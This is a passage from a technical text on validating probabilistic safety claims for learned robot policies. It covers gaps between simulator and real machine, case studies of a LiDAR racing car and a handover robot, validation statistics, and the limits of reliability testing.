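The rule needs no probabilities for the lighting, and it holds even if an adversary picks the worst sequence. For bright and dark periods together, a restriction with $\varepsilon = 0.306$ works. This limits the error probability to 0.518 for two periods and 0.84 for five, which is too high to justify using the system. For bright periods alone, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ works, and the limit for five periods is 0.049.

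The bound of 0.518 is below the 0.551 in the table for two dark periods, but the two figures are consistent because the least favourable start, which gives 0.551, does not satisfy the rule's restriction. Anyone who quotes the bound has to quote the restriction with it.

### Looking for what is missing

Engineers can search for omissions before they have any data. In a hazard analysis, a group goes through the system part by part and asks how each part could fail and what would follow. HAZOP, a version from the chemical industry, uses prompts such as "no", "more", "late" and "reverse". Applied to braking, these prompts reveal "no braking" and "late braking", two different faults that the warehouse model leaves out. The group should either add each fault to the model or write down why it doesn't matter. The results depend on the participants' experience. People who have never worked a night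 shift may not think of the cleaning machine. Faults that are harmless alone but dangerous together are also easy to overlook.

Incident logs make up for some of this, because they contain events that nobody imagined. The modeller can try to retell every recorded accident and near miss as a path through the model's states. If a forklift hit a robot standing in an aisle with a flat battery, no such path exists, and the modeller knows what to add. Logs from other sites with the same robot are useful too. But people don't report every near miss, and last year's log contains nothing about a door that the owner put in last week.

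For whatever remains, the modeller can add a state called "unknown", make it reachable from every other state and count it as a collision. In the PRISM model, after widening the range of `s` to include 3, the line for a clear robot becomes

```
[drive] s=0 -> 0.98985:(s'=0) + 0.01:(s'=1) + 0.00015:(s'=3);
```

and the lines for a close robot get the same extra term. The 0.00015 is the probability budget. It comes from 20,000 steps without anything that the engineers couldn't classify, and it raises the 100-step result to 0.034. This is much less drastic than the 0.83 above, because the budget uses a limit designed for events that never occurred. It is only as good as the log, however, and covers only events that would have looked strange in it. A wet floor may not look strange at all. The robot is still clear or close, but the risk in a close step might be 0.05 instead of 0.02.

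For conditions like a wet floor, the modeller can list the possibilities, build a version of the model for each and let the checker choose the worst. If the wet floor is the worst condition on the list, the robot's 100-step figure is 0.048, and nobody has to estimate how often the roof leaks. The result doesn't cover unlisted conditions. Watson and colleagues list two, bright and dark, each lasting for a full period of 20 steps. Their list doesn't include fog or a floodlight that comes on halfway through a period. Within each period, the model still draws every reading independently, so the bright model assigns ten consecutive errors caused by one patch of glare the same low probability as ten unrelated errors.

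## Check the step from simulator to real machine

Even a model with a careful list of hazards and an allowance for unknown ones describes an idealized machine, while the real one has worn brakes and a dusty sensor. The sim-to-real gap is the difference between a policy's behavior in the model or simulator and its behavior on the real system. It has a few familiar physical causes, and each violates a particular condition behind the robot's computed probability of 0.0194.

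### Physical causes

The warehouse model gives the network the true state, but a real robot has to infer from its sensors whether it is close to an obstacle. Suppose the sensor misses the obstacle in 1 of 20 close steps, and a robot that sees nothing drives on with the same 0.51 risk as one that accelerates. The risk in a close step is then 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.51 = 0.0445, and the 100-step figure rises to 0.043. The robot uses the same weights that the checker analysed, but the second condition fails because the robot in "close" no longer acts like the policy in the chain. The TaxiNet analysis avoided this problem by including the sensor's errors in the model.

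Worn brakes usually violate the fourth condition, that the transition probabilities are right. If braking ends in a collision with probability 0.03 instead of 0.01, the 100-step figure is 0.038. If braking is weaker on a low battery, the third condition fails as well, because the state doesn't include the battery's charge.

Delay is easy to forget because most models apply an action in the same step the policy chooses it. A robot that drives at 1.5 metres per second and reacts after 0.2 seconds covers 30 centimetres before it starts to brake. Its next movement depends on commands that have been sent but not yet carried out, so the model's state has to include them. With four possible actions and a delay of three steps, this multiplies the number of states by up to 64.

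Friction and contact are hard to simulate well. The braking distance is $v^2/(2\mu g)$, where $v$ is the speed, $\mu$ the friction coefficient and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity. At 1.5 metres per second, it is 19 centimetres for $\mu = 0.6$ and 38 centimetres for $\mu = 0.3$, values that might describe the same floor when dry and when wet. Lin and Sun (2025), in *Revealing the Challenges of Sim-to-Real Transfer in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, treat friction as a hidden variable. A robot walking on snow and one on dry ground can be in the same recorded state and still move differently, which breaks the third condition. Lin and Sun also note that the driving simulator CARLA renders detailed scenes but doesn't capture variation in tyre grip well, and that models of robot arms are often wrong when the arm touches something soft.

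Finally, people and other machines react to the policy. Forklift drivers who learn that the robot always gives way may start to cut in front of it. If this raises the chance of becoming close from 0.01 to 0.02, the 100-step figure is again 0.038. This effect won't appear in any amount of data collected before the robot arrived or under an earlier policy that gave way less often.

### A racing car in a hallway

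*Verifying the Safety of an Autonomous Racing Car* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, University of Pennsylvania, 2019) tested how well a proof about a model holds for a real car. The small racing car steers through a hallway with a right-angled turn. Its only sensor is a LiDAR, which sends out laser rays and measures the distance to whatever they hit. A neural network uses these distances to set the steering angle, while the throttle stays constant and gives a top speed of about 2.4 metres per second.

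The team first wrote equations for the car's motion and for the distance each ray should measure, given the positions of the car and the walls. They then trained the networks in this model with two reinforcement learning algorithms, DDPG and its more stable successor TD3. A full scan has 1,081 rays, but most of the networks used only 21 because the verification tool could not handle many more than 40.

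The tool, Verisig, computes a region guaranteed to contain every position the car can reach. The car could start anywhere in a strip 20 centimetres wide, and the team wanted to prove that it stays at least 0.3 metres from the walls for 7 seconds, long enough to take the turn. Starting from the whole strip would make the computed region too wide to prove anything, so they cut the strip into slices 0.5 centimetres wide and verified each separately. Where that failed, they tried thinner slices.

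Of the twelve 21-ray controllers, seven passed. Four were still unverified when the team stopped the runs, and on one the software crashed. All twelve then drove in a real hallway with the same dimensions, ten runs each with most of the reflective surfaces covered and ten with them uncovered. The table counts the runs in which the car did not hit a wall:

| Controllers | Surfaces covered | Surfaces uncovered |
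|---|---|---|
| Seven verified | 64 of 70 | 47 of 70 |
| Five unverified | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |
| Six trained with TD3 | 55 of 60 | 54 of 60 |
| Six trained with DDPG | 54 of 60 | 22 of 60 |

The first two rows cover the same twelve controllers as the last two. With the surfaces covered, the verified controllers crashed in 6 of 70 runs, although the proof rules out every crash in the model. With the surfaces uncovered, they crashed in a third of the runs. Two verified controllers had 0 and 2 safe runs out of 10, while two controllers whose verification never finished had 8 each.

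The training algorithm predicted safety in the uncovered hallway much better than the proof did, though twelve controllers are too few to say why. The slice thickness needed for verification was also a clue to safety. The five controllers that passed with slices of 0.5 centimetres were safe in 45 of 50 uncovered runs, while the two that needed slices of 0.2 centimetres had 0 and 2 safe runs. Ivanov and colleagues suggest that a controller that needs thinner slices may be more sensitive to small changes in its input. A report that gives only the verdict "verified" omits the slice thickness.

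The crashes came from the LiDAR. When a ray hits a shiny surface at the wrong angle, it bounces away, and the car registers open space where there is a wall. The model's equations always return the correct distance, so the model could not represent missing rays, and the fifth condition failed. Covering the shiny surfaces made the real hallway more like the model and eliminated most of the crashes.

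Ivanov and colleagues proved a yes-or-no claim about every starting position in the strip and did not compute a probability. If they had given the same model to a probabilistic checker, with any distribution over those starting positions, the crash probability would have been exactly 0, so the lesson also applies to model-checked probabilities. A proof of "never" is easier to test than a probability, because one crash shows that at least one of the proof's conditions fails, whereas a single collision is compatible with a probability of 0.0194. The road test was more lenient than the proof, since a run counted as safe even if the car came within 0.3 metres of a wall.

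### Putting the fault into the simulator

Ivanov and colleagues then went back to the simulator and deleted five rays at random around the turn, imitating a scan that had led to a real crash. For the four controllers they tried, the simulated results resembled the real ones:

| Controller (neurons per layer) | Safe in simulation, five rays missing | Safe in the uncovered hallway |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG, 64, first | 24% | 0 of 10 |
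| DDPG, 128, second | 51% | 4 of 10 |
| TD3, 64, first | 75% | 9 of 10 |
| TD3, 128, first | 83% | 9 of 10 |

The order is right, and ten runs are too few to show that any of the simulated percentages is wrong. Even a controller that is safe 24% of the time has a 6% chance of failing ten times in a row. However, the team chose the fault after seeing the crashes, so the simulation explains the crashes only after the fact. The algorithms of the time failed to train a controller that could handle the missing rays.

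Four years later, a group that included two of the original authors learned the fault from data. Waite, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*, took 115 recorded runs of the real car and trained a second network to predict, for each position, which rays would go missing. They added its predictions to the original LiDAR equations and simulated four of the old controllers. The third column is for the version that they later used for verification, and the last covers all five sizes of network that they tried:

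| Controller (neurons per layer) | Real runs | Simulated, chosen version | Simulated, all versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG, 64, third | 80% safe | 88% | 82–97% |
| TD3, 64, second | 90% | 92% | 74–92% |
| TD3, 128, second | 90% | 98% | 78–98% |
| DDPG, 128, third | 0% | 29% | 27–32% |

This model is much better than one in which rays never go missing. It separates the bad controller from the three good ones, but it overestimates the bad controller's probability of safety, which it puts at about 29%. That controller crashed in all ten runs, and if the estimate were right, the chance of this would be only about 3%. Imitating the sensor more accurately did not help. From the smallest network to the largest, the share of scans with every ray classified correctly rose from 61% to 100%, but the estimate for the bad controller stayed close to 29%.

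Waite and colleagues measured those accuracies on the training data because they considered 115 runs too few to set some aside for a test. They argue that the simulated drives serve as a kind of test, since the car strays into positions that are not in the recordings. That is reasonable, but the table's percentages for the real car come from the same earlier experiment as the recordings. New runs, preferably in a different hallway, would be much stronger evidence.

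The team then gave one TD3 controller a filter that repairs damaged scans, and proved that the car gets safely round the turn in the new model. This required verifying 8,236 slices at an average of about three hours each, which would have taken 2.8 years if run one after another. Waite and colleagues left testing the verified system on the real car to future work.

### Predicted and measured probabilities

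Few published studies compare a model-checked probability with a frequency measured on hardware. One of the clearest is *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (Webster, Western and colleagues, 2016), which tests a humanoid robot that picks up an object and hands it to a person. The robot lets go only if its sensors indicate that the person is looking at the object, has a hand on it and is pulling gently. Otherwise it keeps checking until a time limit. The robot's controller was hand-written rather than learned, but the step from the model to the machine is the same.

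The team modelled the handover in PRISM and, because it had no data on sensor accuracy, assumed that each sensor is right 95% of the time. PRISM computed a success probability of 0.9999948. Ten volunteers then each practised with the real robot until they had succeeded three times in a row, and made ten attempts that counted. The robot succeeded in 88 of the 100 attempts, short of the required 95%, and failed about 23,000 times as often as predicted.

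To find the cause, the team changed the model step by step:

| Model | Probability of success |
|---|---|
| Original, with guessed sensor errors | 0.9999948 |
| Sensor errors as measured | 0.9999954 |
| A sensor error lasts for the whole attempt | 0.900 |
| The robot can also drop the object | 0.882 |
| Its software can also crash | 0.880 |

Replacing the guesses with measurements made almost no difference. The original model drew a new sensor error at each reading, so a robot that missed the person's pull would soon notice it on another try. The real pressure sensor failed when someone pulled too gently, and that person was likely to keep pulling gently, so the error lasted, like the bad light on the taxiway. Checking only where the 95% came from would have missed this, the main fault in the model.

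The final 0.880 looks like an excellent match for 88 of 100, but it isn't a prediction. Once the robot had a grip on the object, the pressure sensor failed in 7 of 98 attempts and the location sensor in 3 of 98. The robot dropped the object in 2 of 100, and the simulator had suggested a software crash in 1 of 500. The model essentially multiplies these rates:

$$\frac{91}{98} \times \frac{95}{98} \times \frac{98}{100} \times \frac{499}{500} = 0.880.$$

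All but the last factor come from the same 100 attempts that the result is supposed to match. A fair test would compare the result with another 100 attempts, preferably with new volunteers. Two people accounted for 7 of the 12 failures, so a different group of ten could easily give a different rate. Webster and colleagues found no significant effect of experience with robots, but they had only ten people to compare.

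At first, the simulated robot dropped the object in 20 of 100 attempts, while the real robot dropped it in 3 of 100 in a separate test. After the team tuned the simulator, the simulated robot succeeded in 439 of 500 attempts. The simulator also produced the software crash, which had never happened in the real attempts. The team could not rule out the same crash on the real robot, so they added it to the PRISM model.

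Mobile service robots would suit such comparisons well. *The STRANDS Project* (2016) describes robots that record how long each stretch of a route took and whether they got through. Software turns these records into the transition probabilities of an MDP, adjusted for the time of day, and the robot plans a route that favours quick and reliable stretches. Such a robot can compute its chance of success before each trip and record the outcome afterwards. Of the trips with a predicted chance of 0.9, about nine in ten should succeed. Tables of such results are hard to find, although the robots collect most of the data needed.

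Research on planning methods often stops before any comparison with a real machine. *LTL Control in Uncertain Environments with Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees* (2011) computes a success probability of 1 for an indoor surveillance robot from transition probabilities it calls "arbitrarily chosen". These are enough to illustrate a method, but there is no real robot to compare the result with. *Control of Noisy Differential-Drive Vehicles from Time-Bounded Temporal Logic Specifications* (2012) proves that the probability computed on its MDP is a lower bound on the vehicle's chance of success. It also reports a discrepancy between the MDP's probabilities and those from simulating the vehicle, and proposes a less conservative model of the uncertainty as future work. This comparison is still with a simulation, not a real vehicle.

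### Aircraft encounters

Aviation has much better data about the operating environment, but hardly any measured failures. To assess a collision-avoidance system, analysts use an encounter model, which is a statistical description of how aircraft approach each other. They fit the model to radar recordings of real flights, draw many encounters from it, and simulate each one with and without the system. The risk ratio compares how often the aircraft nearly collide in the two cases.

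A simulation that takes its starting positions, speeds and turns from real traffic is far more credible than one that guesses them. But the radar recordings don't show how quickly pilots follow an alert, so that has to come from another source. If the recordings are older than the system, they also can't show how traffic changes once both aircraft carry it and each reacts to the other.

Real collisions are too rare to test the prediction well. Suppose the model predicts one collision in 100,000 encounters. By the 3/n rule, it would take about 300,000 encounters without a collision to show with 95% confidence that the real rate is no higher. Analysts can instead check more frequent events that the model also predicts, such as how often alerts occur and how closely aircraft pass. A good match supports the model of ordinary encounters, but is weaker evidence about the extreme ones in which aircraft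 collide.

### The gap in 2026

The size of the gap depends on the machine, the task and the effort put into the simulator, so no single figure describes it. A recent example shows what can narrow it. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification*, trained networks to balance a pole on a moving cart and to fly a four-rotor drone. After training, their program tests a policy on random simulated scenarios. If it finds no violation in a large enough number of them, it certifies with 99% confidence that the chance of breaking a safety limit, or of falling short of a stated performance level, is at most 1%. For a fixed number of tests, 459 without a violation would be enough. The program then widens the range of starting conditions and repeats the process.

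The team trained two versions, one of them with random noise added to the sensor readings and motor commands. Both passed the same check in simulation and received identical certificates, but they performed very differently on the real cart. The version trained with noise settled within 58 to 86 control steps in all six test conditions, while the other took between 699 and 1,000 steps in runs of 1,000. The drone trained with noise also flew more smoothly and kept closer to its course.

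For comparison, the team flew a conventional controller certified by a mathematical proof based on a simplified linear model of the drone. It failed in the wind from a powerful fan, but both neural policies completed the course in that wind.

Policies from the first stage of training did much worse. They had also passed the check, but for a smaller range of starting conditions. The one trained without noise failed to stabilise the pole. For the drone, neither first-stage policy completed the course in Gazebo, a second and more detailed simulator. Curcio and colleagues conclude that a large verified range is essential for successful transfer. But the later policies had also trained for longer and on more difficult scenarios, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement is due to the larger range.

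On the real machines, the team reports measures such as tracking errors and completion times, but not how often a policy broke a safety limit, so the certified 1% can't be compared with a measured frequency. Their use of Gazebo is still worth copying. Testing a policy in a simulator that other people built, with different assumptions about motors and contact, takes little effort and endangers nobody. A policy that fails there probably depends on a peculiarity of the simulator it was trained in. Success there is weaker evidence about how the policy will behave on the real machine, because both simulators may leave out the same thing, such as a shiny wall.

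## Validate the environment model against the world

Validation means gathering evidence that the environment model matches the world. Only tests on the real machine can reveal effects that two simulators both leave out. Validation works best when the tolerance is set before anyone sees the data, because a tolerance chosen afterward tends to be one the model already meets.

### Fix the claim before looking at the data

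Engineers should first write down the conditions the claim is meant to cover, for instance a particular warehouse, a dry floor, the day shift, and loads up to 20 kilograms. Tests within these limits provide no evidence about a wet floor at night.

They also have to decide how accurate the model must be. Suppose the operator will accept the robot if its chance of a collision within 100 steps is below 0.03, and the model gives 0.0194. If the 0.01 chance of becoming close is exactly right, the computed probability reaches 0.03 when the risk of a collision in a close step is about 0.031, so the tests have to rule out a higher risk. If collisions occur at the predicted rate, this takes about 700 close steps, or two and a half shifts of driving, and involves about 14 collisions.

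If the operator's limit were 0.02, the risk in a close step could be at most 0.0206. Distinguishing 0.0206 from 0.02 would take about 150,000 close steps, which is more than 500 shifts. The team should know this before testing, since it may be cheaper to make the robot safer than to prove that it is barely safe enough.

### Single steps

Next, the team should compare the model's one-step predictions with held-out data, meaning data not used to build the model. The team should collect these data while running the policy that will be deployed.

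In 20,000 held-out steps, the robot will be clear about 19,800 times, and the model predicts that it will become close in 198 of those. If the model is right, chance alone would produce counts from about 171 to 225, so a count of 260 would show that the model is wrong.

The same test is weak for the close steps because there are only about 200 of them. The model predicts 4 collisions, and any count from 1 to 8 would pass. If the real risk were 0.04, twice the model's value, the model would still pass 59% of the time, although the correct 100-step figure would be 0.038. A finding that the data are consistent with the model may therefore mean only that there were few data. It is more useful to report the range of risks consistent with the data and compare it with the tolerance of 0.031.

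One-step data can also test the Markov assumption. The team groups the close steps by what happened before them, such as whether the previous encounter was narrow, and compares what happens next in each group. If the groups differ, the state is missing information that affects what happens next.

### Whole runs

As in the two-aisle warehouse, a model can be right about single steps on average and still give the wrong probabilities for whole runs. Suppose the robot becomes close with probability 0.018 per clear step on busy days and 0.002 on quiet days, and half the days are busy. The frequency pooled over many days is about 0.01, as in the model. But the model's probability of a collision during an eight-hour shift is 0.997, while the correct figure is 0.84.

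Counting how often the robot enters the close state exposes the error. The model predicts 4 to 16 entries in most stretches of 1,000 steps, but the real robot averages about 18 on a busy day and 2 on a quiet one. A few hours of driving on each kind of day are enough to see this, without waiting for a collision.

The final outcome alone would be a poor test. In 100 drives of 100 steps, the model predicts about two collisions, and any number from 0 to 5 would be consistent with that. Errors can also cancel: a model in which the robot gets close twice as often, with half the risk each time, gives a collision probability of 0.0192 instead of 0.0194. The two models differ in how often the robot gets close, which can be measured directly from the log, and they would give different collision probabilities for a new policy that keeps farther away from shelves.

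Near misses are useful because they happen often enough to count. If the log records the smallest distance in every encounter, the team can compare the whole distribution of these distances with the one the model predicts. In the warehouse with a narrow and a wide aisle, two days of this data would have revealed the hidden condition. The comparison requires a model that predicts distances, which is a reason to include more detail than the safety property needs.

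Validation should also check durations, which the warehouse model gets badly wrong. In the model, a close robot either collides or becomes clear at the next step, so every encounter lasts exactly one second. A real robot following a slow pallet truck down an aisle may stay close for ten seconds.

### Runs the model calls impossible

Two close steps in a row have probability zero in the warehouse model. If the sensors correctly record even one instance, it refutes the model, however well the model predicts everything else. When events that the model allows occur unusually often or rarely, the model becomes less plausible but isn't refuted.

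A short program can replay every logged run through the model and list the transitions that have probability zero in the model. It should also flag runs that are possible under the model but far less probable than simulated runs of the same length, because these may contain several unlikely events that share a cause.

The team should also stage such runs, for example by pushing a trolley in front of the robot, covering a sensor, starting with a nearly flat battery or placing the robot where two aisles meet. Staged runs don't show how often anything happens, because they were chosen for being difficult, but they can still reveal transitions missing from the model.

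### Repair the model, then check the policy again

If a transition occurs more or less often than the model predicts, the team can widen its probability range and compute a new worst case, as with the intervals learned from data. If a transition or state is missing from the model, the team has to rebuild the model.

Suppose the logs show that encounters last about three steps on average and that every close step carries the same 0.02 risk. In the rebuilt model, a close robot collides with probability 0.02, stays close with probability 0.65 and becomes clear with probability 0.33 at each step. For the same policy, the checker now gives a collision probability of 0.053 over 100 steps, nearly three times the old figure and well above the operator's limit of 0.03, so the policy no longer passes.

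As with the handover robot, each round of repair needs fresh runs to test it. Teams should also report the number of rounds, since a team that keeps testing and adjusting will eventually pass by luck.

### Data from an old policy

Often the new policy has never run on the real machine, and all the logs come from its predecessor. The model's good agreement with those logs is weak evidence that it is accurate in states that only the new policy reaches.

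Suppose the old policy spent 1 step in 10,000 in the loading bay, and the new one takes a shortcut through it and spends 5 steps in every 100 there. A 20,000-step log of the old policy then contains about two steps in the loading bay, and the model could be completely wrong about both with no visible effect on its average accuracy. If it understates the risk there by 0.01 per step, it understates the new policy's 100-step risk by almost 0.05.

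The same applies to actions. If the old policy always braked, its logs contain no information about accelerating, even in states it visited thousands of times.

For each state and action, the checker computes the expected number of visits per run under the new policy, and the team records this in a table next to the number of logged cases. Rows with many expected visits and few logged cases show where to collect data. Running the new policy in "shadow mode", where it computes actions that nobody carries out, doesn't help much, because the old policy still decides where the robot goes. Slow, supervised runs in the loading bay would help, although the robot may brake better at low speed than at high speed.

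### Functions that bound the gap

Some methods try to measure the gap between a model and a more realistic system at every state, so that a controller can allow for it. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, start from a simple mathematical model that predicts the next state $f(x,u)$ from the state $x$ and the control input $u$. In the more realistic system, the next state $\hat f(x,u,w)$ also depends on random noise $w$. For each component $i$ of the state, such as a coordinate or a heading, they look for a function $\gamma_i$ with

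$$\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}_w[\hat f_i(x,u,w)] - f_i(x,u)\,\bigr| \;\le\; \gamma_i(x,u).$$

The bound therefore concerns the average next state. To find the bound, they cover the state space with sample points, run the realistic system 1,000 times for one time step from each point with each input, and average the results. An optimiser then fits a function that lies above all the measured differences. They add one margin for states between the sample points and another for the error in the averages. A controller that tolerates any deviation up to $\gamma$ should then work for the average behaviour of the realistic system.

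The "realistic system" in both experiments is a simulator, Gazebo for a small wheeled robot and PyBullet for a pendulum. Measuring the gap with data from real hardware is left to future work and would be laborious, because someone would have to put the machine into each chosen state 1,000 times.

In Gazebo, an earlier controller that ignored the noise hit obstacles in 44 of 1,000 runs from one starting position, while the new controller hit none in 1,000 runs. By the 3/n rule, this supports a collision probability below 0.3% from that position in Gazebo. This is better evidence than the theorem, which covers only the average path. The average path can run safely down the middle even if half of the runs hit the left wall and half hit the right wall.

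The paper gives a confidence of 95.95% for the wheeled robot and 93.8% for the pendulum. These figures come from Chebyshev's inequality, by which the average of $N$ draws with variance at most $M$ is off by more than $\delta$ with probability at most $M/(\delta^2 N)$. But for the wheeled robot, the printed values of $M$, $\delta$ and $N$ give a total confidence of about 57%, so at least one printed number must be wrong. The proof also applies the inequality to one state and input at a time, but the controller relies on the bound at every state along its path.

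### Conformance testing

Conformance testing addresses the simpler question of whether the model and the machine do nearly the same thing when given the same commands. The tester records a real run, replays its commands in the model and compares the two paths.

The comparison needs a tolerance in time as well as in space. If the model leaves out the robot's 0.2-second reaction delay, the real robot will often be 30 centimetres from its predicted position, even if it follows the same path. Under a common definition, two trajectories are therefore close if every point on one is within a distance $\varepsilon$ of a point that the other reaches no more than $\tau$ seconds earlier or later.

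This lets us derive a safety margin for the real robot from the model's margin. If the model's path stays at least 40 centimetres from every shelf and the real path stays within $\varepsilon$ = 25 centimetres of the model's, the real robot stays at least 15 centimetres from every shelf. This holds only if the shelves are stationary, because the time tolerance could hide a collision with a moving obstacle such as a forklift.

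The conclusion covers only the runs tested, unless they were drawn at random. If the tester draws 59 runs at random from the intended operating conditions and all conform, then with 95% confidence at most 5% of such runs would fail to conform. A tester who picks the hardest runs is more likely to find a fault but can't calculate such a percentage. If the machine's behaviour is itself random, the tester has to compare distributions over many runs, because a single pair of paths is little evidence.

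### Trials on the real machine

Engineers can also leave the model out and count failures. The formula for hidden faults also gives the number of runs: $0.98^{149}$ is 0.049, so 149 runs without a failure support a failure rate below 2% with 95% confidence. If some runs fail, the team needs more of them:

| Claim, with 95% confidence | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2% | 149 runs | 236 runs | 313 runs |
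| Below 0.1% | 2,995 runs | 4,742 runs | 6,294 runs |

For the warehouse robot, 149 runs of 100 steps take about four hours, and 2,995 take more than ten shifts.

A robot can meet the 2% limit and still be likely to fail the test. If its true collision probability is 0.0194, it gets through 149 runs without a collision only about 5% of the time. To pass with 90% probability, it would need a true rate of about 1 in 1,400. Trials can therefore confirm that a much safer robot meets the limit, but confirming a rate close to the limit takes many more runs.

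The team has to choose the number of runs and the number of permitted failures in advance. If the team starts again after every failed attempt, a robot with a 2% failure rate has a 22% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. Curcio and colleagues retrain a policy whenever their simulated tests find a violation and then restart the tests from zero. Restarting is right for a changed policy, but each restart is another chance to pass by luck.

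Trials avoid the conditions on transition probabilities and missing states because they run in the real warehouse. Interpreting their results still requires assuming that the runs resemble later use and are independent of each other. Trials also put an unproven policy in control of a real machine, which may be unacceptable if a failure can hurt someone.

### Testing a new policy on an old policy's data

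Engineers can sometimes use logs from a safe policy already in service to estimate how a new one would perform. Suppose the warehouse robot's current policy accelerates in 2% of close steps and a candidate would do so in 1%. In 10,000 close steps, the current policy has about 98 collisions after braking and 102 after accelerating. The candidate brakes 0.99/0.98 times as often and accelerates half as often. Weighting the two counts by these ratios gives 99 + 51 = 150 collisions, or a risk of 0.015 per close step. This estimate doesn't require running the candidate or knowing the collision probabilities, which are 0.01 after braking and 0.51 after accelerating.

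*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) builds a deployment test called Dejavu on this idea. A program trains a candidate policy in a simulator while the current policy, the baseline, keeps operating in the real environment, called production. For each production run, Dejavu multiplies the ratios of the candidate's action probabilities to the baseline's step by step and uses the product to reweight the costs, such as one unit for each step in a danger zone. The average of the reweighted costs estimates the candidate's cost in production. The candidate counts as safe if its expected discounted cost is at most a fixed limit.

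To decide when the evidence is sufficient, Dejavu places imaginary bets. It starts with a capital of 1. After each run, it multiplies the capital by

$$1 + \lambda\,(m - Y),$$

where $Y$ is the run's reweighted cost scaled to lie between 0 and 1, $m$ is the limit on the same scale (less a small allowance for costs after the end of the run), and $\lambda$ is the size of the bet, chosen before the run. Cheap runs raise the capital and expensive ones lower it. If the candidate's expected cost were above the limit, the bets would be unfavourable, and the capital would ever reach $1/\alpha$ with probability at most $\alpha$. Dejavu deploys the candidate when the capital gets that high. Because the guarantee covers the whole sequence of bets, the program can look at the result after every batch and stop as soon as it passes.

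A system that keeps improving needs many such tests, and their error probabilities add up. Dejavu therefore divides a total error probability of 0.075 among all future tests, in shrinking shares, and reserves another 0.025 in case the first policy was unsafe. The chance of ever deploying a policy that exceeds the limit is then at most 10%. Dejavu reuses the same production data to test the next candidate after a refusal. When a candidate passes and is deployed, Dejavu reassigns its test's share of the error probability to the next test.

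A bad simulator doesn't weaken this guarantee, because the simulator only proposes candidates and the test uses only production data. If the simulator is too optimistic, its candidates will be closer to the limit in production than in simulation, and the smaller margin will take more runs to confirm. An unsafe candidate has no margin, so no amount of data will make it pass, apart from the permitted error.

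Even a safe candidate can need many production runs to pass. In one of the experiments, the cost limit was 5. By the paper's formula, the first candidate would need at least 850 runs on average if its true cost were 2.5, and at least 2,100 if it were 4. The test stops after 1,024 runs, so it would usually refuse a candidate with a true cost of 4, although that candidate is safe.

The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

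- Costs have a known upper limit.
- The product of the ratios never exceeds a known cap.
- Nobody trains or selects the candidate with production data from the current baseline, so the team can't use the same logs to improve the simulator.
- The first policy is safe, or has passed a test of its own.
- Production runs are independent, start from the same distribution and follow dynamics that don't change.

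The product can become huge if the candidate often does things that the baseline rarely does. Dejavu caps the product, which makes such a candidate look better than it is. Training therefore penalises candidates for differing from the baseline, and the policy improves in small steps. If the baseline never accelerates, the ratio for accelerating has no finite value, and a candidate that does accelerate can't be certified from the logs.

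Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on a simulated running robot with a speed limit, a navigation task with hazards and a small frozen lake. A second simulator with different settings, such as stronger motors or more slipping, stood in for production. Across 20 training runs per task, Dejavu kept to its guarantee and earned more reward than the other safe methods. A method that learned directly in production earned the most reward but often deployed policies that broke the limit.

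These results are encouraging, but the second assumption didn't fully hold. The paper reports that the share of the total weight that remains after the cap, which should be 1, averaged 0.80, 0.92 and 0.98 for the three tasks. If 20% of the weight were missing at every step of the running task, the estimated cost could be up to 20 units too low, compared with a limit of 5. The actual error was probably much smaller, but the theorem doesn't cover those runs. The running task also used 9.57 million production steps on average. At one step per second, the warehouse robot would need about 330 shifts to collect that many.

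### Failures too rare to test

None of this testing can confirm failure rates as low as aviation demands. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that may fail with probability $10^{-9}$ in a ten-hour mission. Such a system fails about once in $10^{10}$ hours, so a single copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait is still 114 years.

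They also examined the shortcut of fixing each fault as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would be good enough after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years. Testing can take less time only if the inputs come faster than in real life. For a learned policy, that requires simulation, which takes its inputs from the environment model that the test was supposed to make unnecessary.

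Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion with Bayesian reasoning. Someone who starts with no opinion about the failure rate and then sees $t$ hours without a failure should give the next $s$ hours a probability of $t/(t+s)$ of being failure-free. After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 1,000 is one half. For 99.9% confidence in the next ten hours, the system must already have run 9,990 hours without a failure. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that the industrial standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level, but also recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

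The usual reply is that nobody relies on trials alone. A verified model, experience with similar machines and the team's design checks all count for something, and a Bayesian calculation can combine them with trials. A cautious version, conservative Bayesian inference, asks the engineers for only a partial opinion and assumes the worst about the rest. Suppose that before the trials they are sure to degree $\theta$ that the failure probability per run is at most $a$. After $n$ runs without a failure, their confidence that it is at most a larger value $b$ should be at least

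$$\frac{\theta\,(1-a)^n}{\theta\,(1-a)^n + (1-\theta)\,(1-b)^n}.$$

With $\theta = 0.8$, $a = 0.001$ and $b = 0.02$, this reaches 95% after 82 runs, compared with 149 for trials alone. For a limit of $b = 0.001$ with $a = 0.0001$, it takes 1,731 runs instead of 2,995. These savings are modest. If the engineers start with $\theta = 0.95$, the formula requires no trials, and the claim depends entirely on their opinion.

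A model-checked probability can inform that opinion but can't replace it. The checker may report 0.0005, but the 0.8 has to express how confident the engineers are that the model, its states and its probabilities are good enough for the real figure to be below 0.001. That confidence should come from validation on data other than the trials, because otherwise the same runs are counted twice.

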